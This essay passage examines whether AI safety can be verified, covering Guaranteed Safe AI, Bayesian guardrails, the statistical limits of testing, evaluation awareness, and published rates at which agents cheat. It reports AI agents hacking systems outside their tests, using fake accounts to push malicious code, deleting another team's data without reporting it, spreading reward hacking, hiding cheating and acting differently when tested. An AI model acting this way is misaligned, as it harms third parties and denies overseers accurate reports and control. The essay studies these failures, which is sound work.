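Setting the argument out this way makes it easier to criticize. If the agent were a superintelligence, a critic could start by disputing the first claim, since the red team would have to match the attacks of a system that outperforms people at almost everything. The red-team exercise would still be useful for weaker agents, whose attacks people can imitate or improve on.

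### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubt that tests alone can support a safety case for very capable systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's safety over several months, and that users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They propose a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
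- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For a program that recommends doses of a painkiller, for example, the world model would describe how each dose affects patients of different weights and with different illnesses. The specification might limit the chance of liver damage to one in a million. The verifier would approve a recommendation only if it could prove that the chance was below that limit.

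The program could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only the program's recommendations. The design so avoids the limits on prediction and explanation. It also avoids the halting problem, since a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't prove safe doesn't have to classify every case correctly.

Specifying values becomes easier, though still not easy, because designers have to describe only the effects people want to prevent, not everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely. Once the system has satisfied it, it gains nothing by optimizing further, which reduces the danger that it will exploit a flawed measure. They want people to set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, which still requires combining people's views, but only about risk.

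But the design depends on two large assumptions: that the specification captures what people mean by harm, and that the world model covers every effect of the AI relevant to harm. Someone also has to persuade developers everywhere to use the method, and a proof can't guarantee that they will.

In 2024, verifying even fairly simple software took a lot of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of this work, and it has begun to. For example, Claude wrote the Lean checker con-leche under a programmer's supervision, along with the proof that it never accepts a false proof. But that proof needed no world model, because fixed rules of logic define what counts as a valid proof. Even if AI could write a proof about a patient, people would still have to work out what it should prove.

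### Proofs about the physical world

Mathematicians choose the axioms they reason from. Brcic and Yampolskiy object that AI systems act in "a physical world for which we do not even know the axioms". A proof about an AI's effects on the world is therefore only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of how such a proof can mislead. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about the software, which depended on the memory working. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

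They also consider the broader objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, while a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

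The last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI could choose a plan that depends only on the parts of the world it understands, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list many ways a person might behave, and that the verifier could check the AI's action against each of them. This would remove the need to predict what a particular person will do, but it would make the verifier very cautious. A customer might attack someone with a kitchen knife, so a delivery robot could never hand one over unless the specification made an exception for crimes that customers commit.

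The risk of an error in the world model also adds up over time. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of being wrong in a way that matters, the guarantee has a 0.3 percent chance of failing within 30 days, but a 31 percent chance within ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass a new check or switch to a safe mode. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that can take over when switching off would be unsafe, as it would be for a self-driving car on the motorway.

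Less ambitious guarantees may come sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips with a reliable remote off switch. These would protect people against only some dangers, but they wouldn't need a model of the whole world.

### When nobody knows which theory is true

A single world model may be wrong in a way nobody suspects. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to limit harm without first deciding which theory of the world is true. They give each theory a weight, which is the probability that it is correct. The weights change as evidence comes in, rising for theories that predicted it well. Suppose an AI is considering an action, and four theories disagree about how dangerous it is:

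| Theory | Weight | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 50% |

A guardrail is a program that blocks actions that are too risky. If it permits at most a 1 percent chance of harm and uses the weighted average of the four theories' estimates, it allows the action, because the average is 0.98 percent. But if C or D is true, the chance of harm is much higher.

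Bengio and colleagues instead drop the theories with too little weight and use the highest chance of harm among the rest. In a simplified version of their rule, a guardrail that drops every theory with less than 5 percent of the weight keeps A, B and C. The highest chance of harm among those three is 4 percent, so the guardrail blocks the action.

The method works because the true theory is unlikely to lose most of its weight, although misleading evidence can lower that weight for a while. If the true theory starts at 10 percent, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.5 percent, a twentieth of that, is at most 5 percent. So a guardrail that keeps every theory with a weight of at least 0.5 percent has at least a 95 percent chance of always keeping the true one. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, the real chance of harm is never higher than its estimate.

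People who want to be more certain of keeping the true theory have to keep more of the far-fetched ones too, so the guardrail blocks more harmless actions. With a cut-off of 0.5 percent, for example, theory D stays in, and the estimated chance of harm rises from 4 to 50 percent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and dies in an "explosion" if a reward is too high. When the guardrail's cut-off was very low, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while a very high cut-off blocked little and the agent often died. At cut-offs in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward but doesn't show that the cautious rule is an improvement in practice.

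The method does help when different explanations fit the same evidence, which is a problem for machines that learn people's wishes from behaviour or rewards. The guardrail can work with several explanations at once. For example, harm may mean harm to people under one theory, but only the harm that sensors record under another. While the sensors work, the evidence fits both theories equally well, so a guardrail with a low enough cut-off is likely to keep both. If tampering with the sensors is also harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

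The guardrail can't help if every action is harmful according to some well-supported theory, as in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, because it would then block everything. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. Calculating the weights exactly is far too much work for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate them, but they ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. They also consider it an open problem whether Guaranteed Safe AI as a whole can succeed.

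### Yampolskiy's answer

Yampolskiy argues against the comparison with aeroplanes and reactors because extinction allows no second try, an AI can think about how to defeat its safeguards, and partial safety is impossible at this scale.

The first is a serious objection, because engineers have learned much of what they know from disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers had developed a better theory. People could improve bridges this way because no collapse killed everyone. They can still learn from small AI accidents, but these may not show how a much more capable system would fail.

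Safety engineering supports the second answer. When the NRC set its trial safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk, and aimed to keep the risk very low by other means. A superintelligence that wanted to escape control would resemble a saboteur more than a worn-out pump. It would also be a common cause of failure for every safeguard it could defeat. Under the FAA's rule for aeroplanes, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and ten such safeguards would count as one unless the developer could show that they were independent. Multiplying ten small probabilities together would not meet that standard.

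The third answer goes too far. Brcic and Yampolskiy compare the question of how much safety is enough to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of heaven outweighs any finite cost because heaven is infinitely good. Similarly, if extinction is infinitely bad, no chance of it is small enough to accept. But half of an infinite loss is still infinite, so a one in a billion chance of extinction would be as bad as an even chance, and nobody would have a reason to make AI safer. Not building superintelligence would also be unacceptable if there were any chance that it could have saved humanity from some other disaster. Yampolskiy himself thinks safer AI is worth working for, so he needs a limit on acceptable risk that is very low but not zero.

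### What yearly risk would be tolerable

The limit for aeroplanes would be much too high. If all of humanity were aboard one aircraft that never landed, and its systems met the overall objective of one accident in 10 million hours, humanity would have a 0.09 percent chance of dying each year and an 8 percent chance over a century.

The limit for a reactor's neighbours is stricter. If AI could add no more than one in two million to each person's yearly risk of death, the chance of extinction would be at most 0.005 percent per century. But this treats the death of eight billion people at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

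In 1980, the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Its formula raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 100 deaths in one accident would count as about 250. The committee was not considering extinction, but under the same formula each death in an extinction would count about 96 times as much as a death in an accident that killed one person. The tolerable risk would then fall to about one in 200 million per year. Anyone who also cares about the future generations who would never live would set the limit even lower.

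Without the demand for certainty, Yampolskiy's answer implies a risk limit somewhere below one in two million per year. Many people who reject his proofs would find that limit reasonable, but it is far below the risk that some people at AI companies expect. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is right, the average risk is at least 1 percent per year, about 20,000 times one in two million.

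A developer who wanted to meet either limit would also need evidence that the risk was that low. Aircraft manufacturers can often point to years of service by similar equipment, but a superintelligence would have no service record.

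## What testing shows about the risk of present systems

People use today's AI systems constantly, and developers can test them as often as their resources allow. If testing can show that any AI system is safe enough, it should be able to show this for today's systems.

### What a clean record proves

If a developer runs a system 300 times and it never fails, she can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, she needs about three billion trials without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one of them fails.

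In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software that controls aircraft or reactors meets its reliability target. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a single copy of the program would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

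Fixing errors during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed errors one by one. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 errors were gone, but the last of these would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

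Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. Some AI systems are a little like this, since a developer with enough computers could run three billion short conversations. But if an agent spends a day on each task, three billion tasks would take 10,000 copies about 820 years. Somebody also has to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it.

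### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more out of each test. A harmless answer looks like a plain success, but the same query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They therefore measure how likely each query is to produce the harmful answer, and look at how that probability rises among the most dangerous queries. In a made-up example, the pattern might look like this:

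| Query | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | Measured |
| Most dangerous 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 (10^−2) | Measured |
| Most dangerous 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 (10^−1) | Forecast |
| Most dangerous 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 (10^−0.5) | Forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the developer can extend the pattern to more queries than she has tested. The real method fits a line of this kind to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set.

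Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can forecast the worst result in a much larger one. They used several Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third underestimated the risk.

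This method improves on counting failures, but it doesn't reach aviation's targets. It worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. Even if that ratio held at much larger scales, a developer would need millions of queries to estimate the risk of a one-in-a-billion event, and the result would be a forecast rather than a bound. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries resemble the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

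### Failures that spread and failures that nobody notices

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, and trials of agents that work together may not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by writing work that passed an automatic check without solving the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. A developer who tested such agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat in a group.

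The rule also requires testers to recognise a failure when it happens. If they notice only half of all failures, *n* trials with no observed failures support an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate, not 3/*n*. In an analysis of cheating on AI benchmarks, NIST warns that its counts are detections by its current tool, not claims about any model's true behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search for security incidents can easily miss one. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later discovered a fourth in a set of records that the scan had overlooked, then searched 481 million records and found no further case as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, and four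 in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude fails, because most of the 481 million records gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents happened in tests where a mistake had connected the model to the internet, although it had been told it was in a simulation.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

More trials don't help if a system behaves differently in tests than elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no test of behaviour can tell two systems apart if they act alike in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. The theorem assumes that testers see only a limited set of situations, that systems can respond to clues about whether they are in a test, and that two such systems exist. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption.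 Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional, not a universal impossibility.

A simulation makes the danger easier to see. Agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always marked the bridge, whereas in real use they were there only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava. Another took the safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Each made 100,000 test runs and 100,000 runs under the conditions of real use:

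| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009 percent | 0.024 percent |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008 percent | 48.381 percent |

A statistician would conclude from the second agent's test results, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than about 0.015 percent of the time. Its actual failure rate was more than 3,000 times higher. The estimate was too low because the tests sampled the wrong situations, not because of an arithmetic error.

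Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It did so every time on new questions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model printed the right label in only 15.9 percent of cases, usually because it didn't print a valid label. So ordinary training can produce a switch of this kind, though this one was crude. The experiment doesn't show that models acquire such switches when nobody trains them to.

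One remedy is to make tests resemble real use, because a system's behaviour can differ between the two only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible guess about which is which is right 55 percent of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more frequent in one than in the other. That limit is reassuring if the concern is a model that cheats half the time, but keeping the difference below one in a million would require that the best guess be right no more than 50.00005 percent of the time. Another remedy is to examine a model's internal activity, but the tools for this are not yet reliable enough to establish whether it would behave differently in real use.

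This problem already affects how people interpret real tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. If better training explains the improvement, the danger has fallen, but if the newer models were better at recognising a test, the danger may not have fallen even though the results improved.

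### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers don't rely on test scores alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in the manner of a safety case that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

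In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

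Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, though it removed none.

A system too limited to cause serious harm poses little risk while those limits last, however it would behave if it were more capable. This supports the view that people can reasonably judge a system safe enough without a proof, but it doesn't support the hope that they could do the same for a superintelligence, which wouldn't have those limits.

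The limits are also getting harder to establish. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up its own development was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic's best tests of this ability no longer distinguish well between models, because the models score too high on them.

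### How often agents cheat

Most published figures on AI safety come from developers' own tests. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched an independent set, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using and did not report it.

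The figures below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
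| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The model at the bottom cheated almost 80 times as often as the one at the top. Impossibility theorems apply equally to both, so the difference must come from how developers build and train their models. This supports the view that engineering can reduce the risk. It also counts against a simple version of Yampolskiy's view, in which control always gets worse as capability increases, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available. A sceptic could reply that a more capable model may also be better at noticing a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but models may still recognise the kind of situation.

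A model's cheating rate also varies by task. In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported on hacking exercises in which all five models it tested cheated. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Most of the models did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

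Even the best result falls far short of the standards regulators set in aviation. At 0.8 percent per run, an agent that does 100 independent tasks has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. Most cheating does little harm, so it is fairer to compare that rate with aviation's limit for minor failures, one in 1,000 flight hours, than with its limit for catastrophic ones. If each run took an hour, the agent's rate would be eight times the limit for minor failures.

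### From cheating to catastrophe

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model's small cheats are a warning about how it will act when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. It also cites Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

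None of this gives a probability of extinction, and the 3/*n* rule can't either. Using that rule to show that AI adds less than one in two million to the yearly risk would require six million years without an extinction. People can only measure lesser failures and estimate what share of them could kill everyone. If systems cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, a billion runs a year would include eight million cases of cheating. To keep the added yearly risk below one in two million, no more than about one case in 16 trillion could end in extinction. That share may be zero for present systems, if METR is right about how limited they are, but nobody can measure it for a system able to kill everyone without first building one.
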